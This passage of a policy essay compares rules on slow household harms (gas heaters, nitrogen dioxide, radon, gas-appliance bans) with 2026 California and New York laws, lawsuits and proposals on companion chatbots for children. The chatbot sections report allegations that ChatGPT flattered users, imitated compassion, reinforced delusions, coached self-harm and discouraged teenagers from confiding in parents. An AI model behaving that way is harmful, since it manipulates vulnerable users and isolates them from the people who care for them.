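Nor does the sensor protect anyone from nitrogen dioxide, as a rough calculation shows. Burning natural gas releases about 445 kilojoules for each mole of oxygen it uses (a mole is a chemist's unit of quantity, and a cubic metre of room air holds about 41 moles of gas). To bring oxygen down from 20.9 to 18 per cent, the heater must use about 1.2 moles per cubic metre, which means burning some 530 kilojoules of gas for each cubic metre of air. At the average emission rate that Traynor and colleagues measured, the NO2 produced along the way would be

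530 kJ/m³ × 14.1 µg/kJ ≈ 7,500 µg/m³

Indoor reactions remove some of this NO2. With the ventilation and removal rates used earlier for the average house, the level settles at

7,500 × 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.86) ≈ 3,500 µg/m³

The sensor would shut the heater off only at that level, which is about seventeen times WHO's one-hour guideline of 200. Even a heater ten times as clean would exceed the guideline before the sensor shut it off. The highest whole-house level that Traynor and colleagues projected was about 2,800, so a working sensor would probably have left all their heaters running.

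None of the commissioners who explained their votes in 1983 and 1984 mentioned nitrogen dioxide, although Berkeley researchers were then measuring emissions from these heaters for the commission. They judged the device by whether it prevented sudden deaths, and by that standard it worked. That standard did not cover the risk to someone who breathes the exhaust every evening for twenty winters.

In 2021, engineers returned to the exhaust itself. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and ventilation engineers, publishes 62.2, a widely used standard for home ventilation. The committee responsible for it proposed to prohibit permanently installed unvented gas heaters, including those with oxygen sensors, in any home that has to meet the standard. Lani (2021) reported the proposal in *ASHRAE Committee Proposes Ban on Unvented Gas-Fired Space Heaters*, written for a trade association of public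 gas utilities. The association opposed the ban, and critics told the committee that published data did not support it. The proposal did not cover portable heaters, and it would bind only builders and owners whose local code, contract or funding requires them to follow 62.2.

### Building radon protection into a house

A builder can build radon protection into a house much as a manufacturer builds protection into a heater. Before pouring the concrete floor, the builder lays a bed of gravel so that soil gas can move underneath, covers it with plastic sheeting, and runs a pipe from the gravel up through the house and out above the roof. The builder then seals the cracks and gaps in the floor. The heated rooms warm the air in the pipe, which rises and draws soil gas out from under the floor before it can leak indoors. Most builders also leave an electrical connection near the pipe in case the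 owner later needs a fan.

The parts typically cost a few hundred dollars in a new house. Nationally, one home in 15 is above the action level and a repair costs $1,826 on the estimates of Krop and colleagues, so avoiding those repairs saves about $120 for each house built. On the Reading Prong, where 44 per cent of the homes that Pennsylvania tested were above the level, the saving is about $800. A requirement confined to high-radon areas therefore pays for itself in avoided repairs, but a national one probably does not. The argument for a national rule has to rest on the homes below the action level. Their owners would never have paid for a repair, but the pipe lowers their radon too, and these homes seem to account for most radon deaths.

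The pipe is less automatic than the heater's sensor. Without a fan, its suction is weak and varies with the weather, so the occupants still need to test the air after they move in. If they don't, they may live for years with a pipe that removes too little radon.

### California's audit law for companion chatbots

California has applied the same idea to companion chatbots. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after exchanges with ChatGPT. The bill passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the bill.

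The law protects people under 18. An operator must work out users' ages, mainly from a signal the device or app store supplies, or else give every user the children's protections. The main duties below come from the enacted text, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| Duty | What an operator that admits children must do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, summarise the results of its tests for each covered harm and describe its methods, including the public benchmarks and outside experts it consulted. An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify doing so |
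| Mitigation | Take and document measures that reasonably mitigate every child safety risk the assessment identifies |
| Default settings | Switch off push notifications and memory between conversations (with exceptions from age 16), and limit use to one hour a session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings |
| Conduct | Take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from, among other things, expressing romantic interest, discouraging breaks, flattering the child excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support |
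| Crisis response | Refer children to a crisis service. If the threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, notify a parent with a linked account or give the child a direct route to a helpline |
| Independent audit | Obtain one by 1 January 2029, or before a later first release, then every two years, and before any substantial modification that the assessment shows would increase the risk to children |

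The covered harms are foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe and foreseeable psychological harm to a reasonable child, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. Auditors must report whether the operator has adopted and followed policies to comply, and describe how it tested its safeguards. The operator sends a summary to the Attorney General and publishes a shorter one. The Attorney General can obtain the full report "for cause" but must keep it confidential. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue need no audit before 2032. The act has two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether a separate bill, AB 1405, takes effect by 1 January 2027. If AB 1405 does not take effect by then, the version that applies also sets rules for the auditor's independence and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty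 of perjury.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over actual harm caused by breaches of the rules on crisis response, settings and conduct, but not over a poor risk assessment or a missing audit.

Most of the duties begin on 1 July 2027. The act also deletes the rules for known minors in SB 243, the 2025 law, and nothing in the text delays that deletion. The older law's reminders every three hours therefore apparently lapse on 1 January 2027, six months before the new protections start.

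The time limits are most like a safeguard against cumulative harm, because they limit the dose without requiring the child to notice anything. The risk assessment is looser, because the law sets no level of harm that a chatbot must stay below. An earlier draft required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of a covered harm to a minor, but the final version omits that general duty, as the bill's record at CalMatters shows. A child who gradually drops a few friends may not have suffered "severe" harm, so a company could find no covered harm even if its product leaves many children somewhat lonelier.

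Adults get these protections only if the operator chooses not to determine users' ages. The act borrows SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so it leaves out most home agents too.

### Liability as a push towards safer design

A regulator who writes a rule in advance has to know what to require. Courts need less knowledge to push manufacturers towards safer products, because they can make a manufacturer pay when its bad design hurts someone. In American product liability law, an injured person can argue that the design was defective or that the manufacturer failed to warn of a danger that was not obvious. Most courts decide a design claim by weighing the product's risks against its benefits. A more demanding test requires the injured person to point to a reasonable alternative design. Someone poisoned by an American gas heater in 1979 could have pointed to the two-dollar sensor on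 European models.

Gordon-Tapiero, in *A Liability Framework for AI Companies*, applies both kinds of claim to chatbots. She argues that courts could find a companion defective if its maker designed it to maximise engagement and encourage dependence. She also argues that companies that know their companions harm vulnerable users should at least warn those users. Courts could then decide case by case what counts as a defect, while people continued to enjoy the products. An alternative design is easy to imagine, since a companion that suggested a break after an hour would still provide much of the same company.

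Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, emphasizes the information about harm that lawsuits bring out. Drug companies learn about side effects after a medicine goes on sale, and the threat of lawsuits gives them a reason to keep looking and to update their warnings. Regulators can then use what the companies find. She expects AI to need both liability and rules set in advance, with liability filling the gap until regulators know enough to write good rules. She also argues that courts should treat AI as a product because it can cause harm on a huge scale, although the law has traditionally distinguished products from services and physical goods from information.

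Causation is hard to prove when harm builds slowly, as it does with radon. A family can try to use saved conversations to show that a chatbot encouraged a particular suicide attempt. But someone who has become isolated over three years will struggle to separate the chatbot's effect from that of a divorce, a move or depression. Product liability is therefore likely to make companies work hardest on preventing harms that leave a record.

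State governments can avoid part of this problem. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The states coordinated the suits and used the same lawyers (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The claims rest on consumer protection and public nuisance law rather than product liability (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). A state that alleges deception about safety can rely on what the company told the public and does not have to trace every user's injury.

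The complaints are still largely about design. The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and had it imitate compassion to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. The states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. They also want to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models, which has little to do with harm in the home.

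OpenAI replied that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. According to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the company introduced a version for teenagers in August, and the allegations may all concern earlier events. The states doubt that the current version is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media has said some of its protections do not work as intended.

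Florida sued separately in June 2026. Its suit is closer to Gordon-Tapiero's approach because it includes claims of negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. California's attorney general also sued in November, accusing the company of deceptive safety claims, according to the Associated Press' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

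In August 2026, Meta settled state lawsuits for $18 billion and agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram, the Associated Press reported. The measures bound only Meta, which promptly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. An industry-wide standard would have covered all the companies at once.

### Do standards freeze designs or serve the industry?

Critics of product standards worry that a rule locks in existing technology. Commissioner Stuart Statler made this argument when he voted to revoke the heater standard in 1984. He complained that the standard required an oxygen depletion sensor "and nothing else", so a manufacturer could not replace the sensor with one of the new devices that measured carbon monoxide directly. Such a device might have worked sooner and more accurately.

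This is a good argument against the way the commission wrote that rule. The commission could instead have required any heater to shut off before carbon monoxide in a closed room passed a set level, and let manufacturers choose the method. American heaters had no sensor for two decades after European ones did, which also counts against the idea that freedom from rules brings quick innovation.

The other worry is that the industry will write the rules. It did so for heaters, and its voluntary standard was better than the official one in some respects because it also covered burns and fires. Companies know their products and can update a voluntary standard faster than a federal agency can amend a regulation. But a company has little reason to volunteer a limit on a harm that nobody can trace to it, so outside pressure is most necessary for cumulative harm.

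Both worries have surfaced over chatbots. In April 2026 a business coalition called SB 1119 a step in the right direction but opposed it unless legislators amended it (California Chamber of Commerce, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, 2026). By July the coalition was objecting to "overly prescriptive and burdensome compliance obligations", according to a California Assembly committee analysis, and a startup group complained of disproportionate costs. The audit exemption for smaller companies answers part of that complaint. New York's law of October 2026, which bans a dozen "unsafe" features in chatbots that talk to children, has the opposite problem. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that some of its categories are vague (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026), and it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends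 and prohibited behaviour begins.

California's risk assessment is unlikely to freeze chatbot design, because each company chooses its own tests and safeguards. But a company can therefore choose tests it expects to pass, and it also hires and pays the auditor. Anyone with a sealed room can buy a gas heater and check that the sensor works, but only the auditor sees most of a chatbot company's evidence. The state could reduce this problem by requiring every operator to run a few standard tests and publish the results, such as how often a chatbot urges a lonely teenager to keep talking. It could revise the tests every year or two as the products change.

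## The case for keeping the product out of the home

A safeguard inside a product stops only the harms its designers had in mind. The oxygen depletion sensor dealt with carbon monoxide, but nitrogen dioxide from a gas heater with the sensor could still rise to many times WHO's one-hour guideline. Some people conclude that regulators should keep the worst products out of homes altogether, which in this case would prevent exposure to both gases from the heater.

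Supporters also argue that the people exposed often did not choose the product. Children don't choose the kitchen stove, and neither do most tenants. A warning label can inform the person who unpacks the appliance, if they read it, but not the family that rents the flat twelve years later. A gas pipe lasts even longer, and the builder who installs it decides for everyone who will live there. Choosing electricity is also easiest during construction, because nobody has to open a wall or replace a fuse box.

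This reasoning is weaker for an adult who owns the house, lives there alone and likes cooking on gas. Defenders of a ban can answer that he will sell the house one day, but that is a better reason to ban the gas pipe than the stove, which the next owner can replace.

### What the gas rules cover

American politicians argue about "gas bans" as if they emptied kitchens of stoves. The actual rules are much narrower.

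New York City Council's *Local Law 154* (2021) prohibits new buildings from burning any fuel that emits at least 25 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. Natural gas emits about 53 kilograms. The law therefore covers gas cooking ranges and clothes dryers as well as furnaces, according to the NYC Department of Buildings' *LL154 of 2021*.

New York State followed in 2023 with the All-Electric Buildings Act, which bans fossil-fuel equipment in new buildings to "support the goal of zero on-site greenhouse gas emissions", in the words of the state energy law published by FindLaw. The ban has not taken effect. In November 2025 the state agreed to delay it during a legal challenge, according to Harris Beach Murtha's *New York Agrees to Delay Implementation of the All-Electric Buildings Act*. A federal appeals court upheld both the city and state laws in June 2026,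 but the state ban remains on hold until the litigation ends, according to *New York, California Appellate Courts Uphold Appliance Gas Bans* by the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), one of the plaintiffs.

The South Coast Air Quality Management District (South Coast AQMD), which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, restricts sales according to emissions. Its *Rule 1146.2. Emissions of Oxides of Nitrogen from Large Water Heaters* (2024), which also covers small boilers and the process heaters that heat materials in factories, lowers the permitted emissions of nitrogen oxides (nitric oxide and NO2 together) to zero in stages. Nobody may make, sell or install a unit that exceeds the limit. A separate rule covers ordinary household water heaters.

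The district also tried to regulate household appliances, though more gently. Its proposal would have set zero-emission sales targets for furnaces and water heaters, starting at 30 per cent in 2027 and reaching 90 per cent by 2036, with surcharges on gas models sold above the allowance (Legal Planet, *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?*, 2025). The board rejected it 7–5 on 6 June 2025, according to South Coast AQMD's *Proposed Amended Rules (PAR) 1111 and 1121*. One member objected to the cost for households, and the US attorney in Los Angeles had warned the board to expect a legal challenge (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

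Regulators around San Francisco adopted a rule for household water heaters in 2023. They have since weakened it with a year's delay and a list of exemptions, announced in the Bay Area Air District's *Air District Board of Directors adopts water heater rule amendments* (2026).

| Rule | What it stops | Start | Main exemptions | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 154 | Burning gas or oil in new buildings | Permit applications from January 2024 for buildings under seven storeys, and from July 2027 for taller ones | Commercial kitchens, hospitals, laundromats, laboratories and emergency power; gas for hot water until July 2027, except in one- and two-family houses; later dates for affordable housing | Climate |
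| New York State, All-Electric Buildings Act | Fossil-fuel equipment in new buildings | On paper, 31 December 2025 for buildings of up to seven storeys and the end of 2028 for the rest | Restaurants, hospitals, factories, farm buildings, manufactured homes and emergency power; sites that the electricity grid cannot reasonably supply | Climate |
| Los Angeles area, Rule 1146.2 | Making, selling or installing large water heaters, small boilers and process heaters that emit nitrogen oxides | 2026 to 2029 in new buildings and 2029 to 2033 in existing ones, depending on the type | Extra time where the utility cannot yet provide enough power | Outdoor smog |
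| San Francisco Bay Area, Rule 9-6 | Replacing a household water heater with one that emits nitrogen oxides | January 2028, or 2033 in blocks of flats | Low-income owners; homes with too little space or electrical capacity; small heaters and mobile homes | Outdoor smog and fine particles |

The stated grounds explain some odd gaps in the rules. Furnaces, boilers and water heaters normally send their exhaust up a flue, so replacing them improves outdoor air but does little for indoor air. Stoves release their exhaust into the room, but neither Californian rule covers them. The New York laws do cover stoves, because stoves also emit carbon dioxide. But the city allows burners that aren't connected to the building's gas supply, as long as people use them only now and then and not for heat or hot water, so someone in an all-electric flat could legally cook on a portable gas burner now and then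 with the windows shut.

Health is part of the public argument. The Bay Area district estimates that pollution from gas water heaters and furnaces causes as many as 85 premature deaths and 15,000 asthma attacks in the region each year. *Blakeman slams NY's pending ban on gas appliances in new homes* (Clukey, 2026) reports that environmental groups praised New York State's law for protecting public health as well as the climate. But the Bay Area rule targets what the appliances add to smog and fine particles, and no rule in the table is legally based on the health of the cook.

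### Bans that rest on indoor harm

Unvented heaters are the closest example of a product that regulators ban for its effects indoors. The CPSC proposed a ban in 1978 because of deaths in the home, but settled for requiring a sensor. California's Health and Safety Code still bans the sale of unvented heaters for home use. It exempts electric heaters and decorative gas logs for vented fireplaces, so it clearly targets exhaust released into the room. Some other places already had bans when the federal heater standard took effect in 1981. The CPSC also banned formaldehyde foam insulation in 1982, but a court overturned that ban the next year.

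The law makes it easier to justify a ban by outdoor pollution than by indoor pollution. Stempel (2026), in *Los Angeles-area gas appliance ban upheld by US appeals court*, reported for Reuters that the Los Angeles district adopted its rule partly to comply with federal ozone standards. The district can also calculate how many tons of nitrogen oxides each measure removes. There is no agreed standard for indoor NO2, so an agency worried about kitchens has no limit to enforce. The gas rules are therefore the wrong precedent for banning a household product because it slowly harms its users. The heater bans are better precedents, but the CPSC acted in response to sudden deaths.

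### Why the benefit comes slowly

These rules mostly leave existing appliances in place. Both New York laws apply only to new buildings, and the state law expressly lets owners of older buildings keep installing and maintaining gas equipment, including stoves. The Bay Area rule applies only when a water heater needs replacing.

The Los Angeles rule is stricter because it forces owners to retire units after 15 to 25 years, depending on the type, though it exempts small businesses and houses with up to four families from this requirement. According to South Coast AQMD's *Notice of Decision* (2024), the rule will affect about 1,070,000 units and should cut nitrogen oxides by 5.6 tons a day by 2058, 34 years after the board adopted it.

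Simple arithmetic shows why. Gas and oil appliances can last 15 to 20 years, according to Urban Green Council (2021), which helped to shape the city law. Take a 15-year life and assume that appliances of every age are equally common. One in 15 then needs replacing each year, and a rule that applies at replacement converts this share of them after t years:

share converted = (1 − exempt share) × t/15

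With no exemptions, two thirds of owners would have switched from gas water heaters after ten years. The Bay Area amendments let up to half of owners skip the switch, according to CalMatters' *New deadline for phaseout of gas water heaters gives Bay Area homeowners* (2026). If half do, a third will have switched after ten years, and the share will never exceed half unless the exemptions end.

A rule for new buildings works more slowly. If builders add 1 per cent of today's housing stock each year and nobody demolishes any homes, new homes will make up one in eleven homes after ten years and one in six after twenty. Some of those new homes would have been all-electric even without the rule.

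The New York laws leave out old buildings with old stoves, where low-income tenants are more likely to live. This is a problem for people who support bans in order to protect children and tenants.

### New York's ban on companion features for children

A chatbot company can change its product for every user in one update, so a ban on a feature can take effect without waiting for old products to wear out. New York's new law on children and chatbots takes advantage of this. *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that lawmakers passed the bill, S9051B, in June 2026, unanimously in the Assembly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, citing "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped" (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*), and it takes effect nine weeks later, on 1 January 2027.

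New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers any generative AI system that people can talk or write to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It is much broader than the state's 2025 law on AI companions and includes general chatbots. Customer service bots and tools for efficiency, research or technical help are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics. It therefore covers a home agent that pays the bills but will also chat about anything, whereas the 2025 law mostly did not cover such agents.

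With a user under 18, a covered chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel emotions, even as a fictional character;
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them;
- offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals, even when the user asks;
- flatter the user or engage in sycophancy;
- bring up the user's emotions, beyond replying directly to what the user has said;
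- use anything about the user's health, well-being or personal life that it learned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session;
- deceive minors about being a machine without feelings;
- simulate companionship, or deceive minors, in any other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation;
- endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, unlawful drug or alcohol use, or drug or alcohol abuse;
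- encourage the user to keep the conversations secret, withdraw from other people or avoid seeking help from suitable adults or professionals;
- put keeping the user engaged ahead of its own safety guardrails;
- produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

Some of these rules have clear limits, and others don't. The memory rule sets a twelve-hour limit, which a tester could check in a day. The flattery rule sets no clear limit, so it is uncertain whether a chatbot that praises a good essay breaks it. The relationship rule could cover a homework helper that calls itself the child's tutor.

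Four of the rules mainly cover content that could do serious harm quickly. Most of the others address attachment, which builds up over weeks. The memory rule probably does the most to limit cumulative harm, because a chatbot that doesn't store a child's troubles from one day to the next can hardly deepen a friendship over weeks. Unlike California's SB 1119, the act doesn't limit hours of use, but it also doesn't let parents turn the banned features back on.

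Operators may offer these features only to people they have established are adults. Anyone whose age is unknown gets the restricted version, including an adult who refuses the check. Operators must use the age-checking methods that New York permits under its law on addictive social media feeds, or a reasonable method until those rules are in force. They can take a user's word only if the user claims to be a minor. They must offer more than one method, at least one of which needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous. They must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires them to keep it.

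The attorney general enforces the act and can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, repayment of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. The act does not define what counts as one violation. If a court counted each affected child as a violation, a feature that reached 1,000 children could cost an operator up to $25 million. Operators cannot use their terms of service to avoid liability, but the act gives families no right to sue.

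### Approval and recall for companion bots

In *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, the law professor Gaia Bernstein (2026) makes a broader proposal. She argues that companion bots are harmful in three ways: they lack guardrails against things like suicide and sexual exploitation, they encourage dependence because their makers profit from engagement, and they may weaken people's social skills. She points out that American drug companies must show that a medicine is safe before selling it, while software usually faces such a test only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. She wants regulators to look at a product's effect on health, whatever its maker intended.

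Under her scheme, a company would have to show before launch that its bot stays within guardrails and does not encourage excessive use or displace human relationships. For the many bots already in use, she proposes giving a regulator the power to recall a product until the company fixed it, which the company could often do through a remote software update, as some carmakers already do. Companies would also have to report harmful effects and changes in how people use their bots, such as the hours they spend with them. She leaves open whether the Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Trade Commission or a new body should hold the power.

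Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, and Bernstein thinks this is because companies know the regulator could order them. The history of gas heaters supports her view, since the CPSC only had to threaten a ban. She also argues that a company cannot easily make its AI companion less addictive unless its competitors do the same, because users would drift to theirs.

She also says that bills to keep minors away from companion bots are really recalls, because a company can redesign its product and return, and that calling them bans makes people think of a nanny state. This is only partly convincing. A recall normally follows evidence that a particular product is defective, whereas an age restriction removes a whole class of products without examining each one. And a company can return only if the law specifies what to fix, which New York's list of features does reasonably well.

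A regulator could test a bot's guardrails in an afternoon of hostile prompts, but showing that the bot does not displace human relationships could take years of following users and a similar group of non-users. Requiring such proof for pre-market approval would in practice ban the products for at least a few years, but a short trial could easily miss the slow harm that Bernstein most wants to prevent. She acknowledges that the products change after launch, so even a good trial would have tested an older version.

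### Bills in Congress and AI toys

Bernstein discusses three federal proposals. The GUARD Act would bar minors from using bots that simulate human relationships. The CHAT Act would let minors use them with a parent's consent. She considers this too weak because children get round parental controls and companies have little incentive to enforce them. The Youth AI Privacy Act would restrict how companies collect minors' data or target advertising at them. All three were proposals when she wrote in May 2026, and in late October Levy described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. President Trump has warned states not to regulate it themselves.

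In January 2026 Steve Padilla, the California state senator behind SB 1119, introduced SB 867, which would impose a four-year moratorium on toys containing companion chatbots.

New York's act covers such toys without mentioning them, because its definition includes systems that people talk to aloud. From January, a talking bear that tells a four-year-old it loves her would break the law, though it could still answer her questions about dinosaurs. Its maker will have difficulty checking who is using it, so it is safest to treat every user as a child.

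### What people would use instead

The main objection to a ban is that people lose something they value and may turn to something worse. Opponents of the 1978 heater proposal made this objection, and it applies to gas rules today, since a household that cannot afford a heat pump may keep patching an old water heater. Others object to losing the choice itself. Bruce Blakeman, then a Republican candidate for governor of New York, told reporters that "you shouldn't make people have to do something that they don't want".

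How serious the problem is depends on the substitute. An electric stove has no flame to produce NO2, so the cook breathes cleaner air. An electric heater on bad wiring is a fire risk. This is a good reason to start with new buildings, which have new wiring, even though it delays the benefit. The Bay Area's exemptions for low-income owners and weak electrical panels serve a similar purpose, but they leave more gas heaters in use.

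The substitutes for an AI companion are harder to predict. A teenager might talk to friends instead, borrow an adult's account or find a foreign app with no safeguards. Some users could also lose real help. Bernstein cites a study in which 3 per cent of Replika users said the companion had halted their suicidal thoughts. She also notes that adults have been greatly distressed when companies changed their companions' personalities, but she takes this as a reason for regulators to act before more people become attached.

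She would counter evasion by working through intermediaries. Apple and Google could remove apps that break the rules from their American stores, and payment companies could refuse to serve the operators, as they have done with online gambling. She expects enough compliance to change what most companies build, though not perfect compliance. That seems realistic for popular apps. These measures would do little to stop a determined teenager from downloading a model and running it on a home computer, though few teenagers are likely to do so.

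New York's act avoids part of the problem by still allowing children a chatbot that can explain algebra. But its memory rule creates a problem the drafters do not seem to have addressed. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she has thought about hurting herself. On Wednesday the chatbot is not allowed to use what she said, even to ask whether she has talked to anyone, because the act makes no exception for her safety. Supporters could reply that she needs an adult who will remember, and the act does forbid the chatbot to steer her away from one, but it does not require the chatbot to alert anyone.

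## How much harm home air does, and how much proof a regulator needs

A regulator who bans a household product, or makes shops put a warning on it, may have to defend the decision in court. American judges blocked a ban on formaldehyde foam insulation in 1983 and a warning label for gas stoves in 2025 because they found the evidence of harm inadequate. Judging those rulings requires some understanding of how researchers estimate a harm that nobody can trace in a single patient. Radon is the best place to start because some people breathed so much of it at work that the effect was unmistakable.

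### From miners to living rooms

By the 1500s people knew that miners in the Erz Mountains, on today's German-Czech border, often died of lung disease. Doctors later identified the disease as lung cancer, and scientists suspected radon after finding high levels of it in the mines. Krop and colleagues' analysis for the EPA relies on two large studies of miners, in which researchers estimated how much radon each miner had breathed and compared it with later deaths from lung cancer. In 1999 BEIR VI, a committee of the US National Research Council, combined data on 11 groups of miners, covering 68,000 people and 2,700 deaths. The Pooled Uranium Miners Analysis (PUMA) of 2022 covers almost 58,000 uranium miners hired since 1960, whose exposures were lower and better recorded than those of earlier miners.

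These studies measure exposure in working level months (WLM). One WLM is 170 hours, about a month's work, in air with a set concentration of radon's decay products. On the EPA's assumptions, someone whose home is at the action level of 4 picocuries per litre takes in about 0.58 WLM a year. BEIR VI expressed its result as an excess relative risk, the proportion by which radon raises a person's chance of dying of lung cancer at a given age:

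excess relative risk = β × (w₁ + 0.78 w₂ + 0.51 w₃) × φ × ω

Here w₁ is the exposure from 5 to 14 years ago, w₂ the exposure from 15 to 24 years ago, and w₃ anything earlier. Older exposure counts for less, and exposure in the last five years does not count. The EPA sets β, the risk per WLM, at 0.0633. The factor φ falls with age, from 1 below 55 to 0.09 from 75 onwards. The factor ω is 2 for people who have never smoked and 0.9 for current and former smokers.

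A woman of 70 who has spent 40 years in a house at the action level has a weighted exposure of 5.8 + 0.78 × 5.8 + 0.51 × 8.6, or about 14.7 WLM, and φ at her age is 0.29. Radon raises her risk by 0.0633 × 14.7 × 0.29 × 2 = 0.54, or 54 per cent, if she has never smoked, and by 24 per cent if she has. The radon still puts the smoker in more danger, because her 24 per cent increase applies to a much higher starting risk.

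Few homes have as much radon as the mines did, so researchers also looked for the effect in homes. They measured radon in the homes where people with and without lung cancer had lived over the previous 30 to 35 years. Each study was too small to give a clear answer, so research teams combined them. The largest combined analysis, of European studies, estimated that the risk of lung cancer rises by 1.37 per cent per WLM, regardless of age or smoking habits. Thirty years in a home at 100 becquerels per cubic metre would raise the risk by about 16 per cent, and thirty years at the American action level by about 24 per cent.

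Krop and colleagues ran all three models on American data for 2010. The risks in the table are for lifetime exposure at the national average of 1.25 picocuries per litre.

| Evidence | Lung cancer deaths a year from radon | Lifetime risk, people who have smoked | Lifetime risk, never smoked | Return per dollar, testing and repairing existing homes | Return per dollar, new homes in high-radon areas |
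|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European home studies | 12,000 | 0.7–0.8% | 0.1% | $7.38 | $25.99 |
| BEIR VI miners, scaled by the EPA | 19,000 | 1.1% | 0.2% | $10.08 | $35.53 |
| PUMA miners | 31,000 | 1.8–2.0% | 0.2% | $15.27 | $53.80 |

The EPA's usual figure of 21,000 deaths a year comes from an earlier calculation for 1995 and is well within this range. The highest estimate is about two and a half times the lowest, but the estimates from three bodies of evidence on very different exposures are all in or near the tens of thousands. In each model, people who have smoked face at least five times the risk from radon that people who have never smoked do.

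### The dispute over low doses

All these figures assume that risk rises in proportion to exposure, however small the exposure is. The argument for this is that an alpha particle does the same damage to the cell it hits whether the air holds much radon or little, so halving the radon halves the number of cells hit. Sceptics reply that cells can repair damage, or die before they turn cancerous, and that the body may cope better with a few hits than with many. If so, low levels would do less harm than the figures assume, or none.

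The European home studies narrow this dispute because they found a statistically significant trend even at levels near the action level. They cannot settle whether radon causes harm at 1 picocurie per liter, where any effect is too small for them to detect.

The case for repairing the worst houses holds even if low levels of radon are harmless, but the case for putting a pipe in every new house depends heavily on the assumption that harm rises in a straight line from zero exposure. Suppose, as an extreme case in the sceptics' favour, that only the radon above 4 picocuries per litre did any harm. On the distribution that Krop and colleagues use, homes above the action level average about 7 picocuries. A repair that brings them down to 1 removes 6, of which 3 would count. Testing and repairing existing homes would still return about $5 per dollar on the EPA's main model and nearly $4 on the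 European one. The estimated national toll would shrink far more, to about an eighth, or some 2,600 deaths a year.

The other assumptions in the EPA's benefit-cost analysis matter less. If only half the households with a bad test made repairs, instead of 85 per cent, the return per dollar would fall from $10.08 to $8.86. The programme would stop paying for itself only if the average American home had about 0.3 picocuries per litre, a quarter of what the national survey found. That survey is more than thirty years old, but nobody thinks levels have fallen that far. Krop and colleagues also compare radon work with programmes to help smokers quit, which they say return $0.86 to $2.52 per dollar. The comparison favours radon work because the smoking studies mostly counted medical costs and lost work, while the radon analysis also includes a dollar value for each death avoided.

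### How to calculate the share of an illness

The radon figures are attributable fractions, estimates of the share of an illness that would disappear if the exposure did. Suppose that unexposed people fall ill at a rate of 1, and exposed people at a rate of RR, the relative risk. If a proportion p of the population is exposed, the average rate is 1 + p(RR − 1). The part that exceeds 1 is the excess, so its share of the total is

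attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

For radon, p is 1 because everybody breathes some. The European studies imply that thirty years in an average home raise the risk of lung cancer by 7.4 per cent, so the share of lung cancer attributable to radon is 0.074/1.074, or 6.9 per cent. Lung cancer killed about 157,000 Americans in 1995, and 6.9 per cent of that is about 10,800, close to the 12,000 that Krop and colleagues get from the full model.

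Gruenwald, Seals and colleagues (2022), in *Population Attributable Fraction of Gas Stoves and Childhood Asthma*, did the same calculation for gas stoves. They took a relative risk of 1.34 from a 2013 meta-analysis, which combined the results of earlier studies, and the proportion of children living with gas stoves from a federal housing survey. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times with slightly different inputs to allow for sampling error. They estimated that 12.7 per cent of current childhood asthma in the United States is attributable to gas stoves, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6.3 to 19.3. State estimates vary only because stove ownership does. The share is 21.1 per cent in Illinois, where 79.1 per cent of households with children cook with gas, and 3 per cent in Florida, where 9.1 per cent do.

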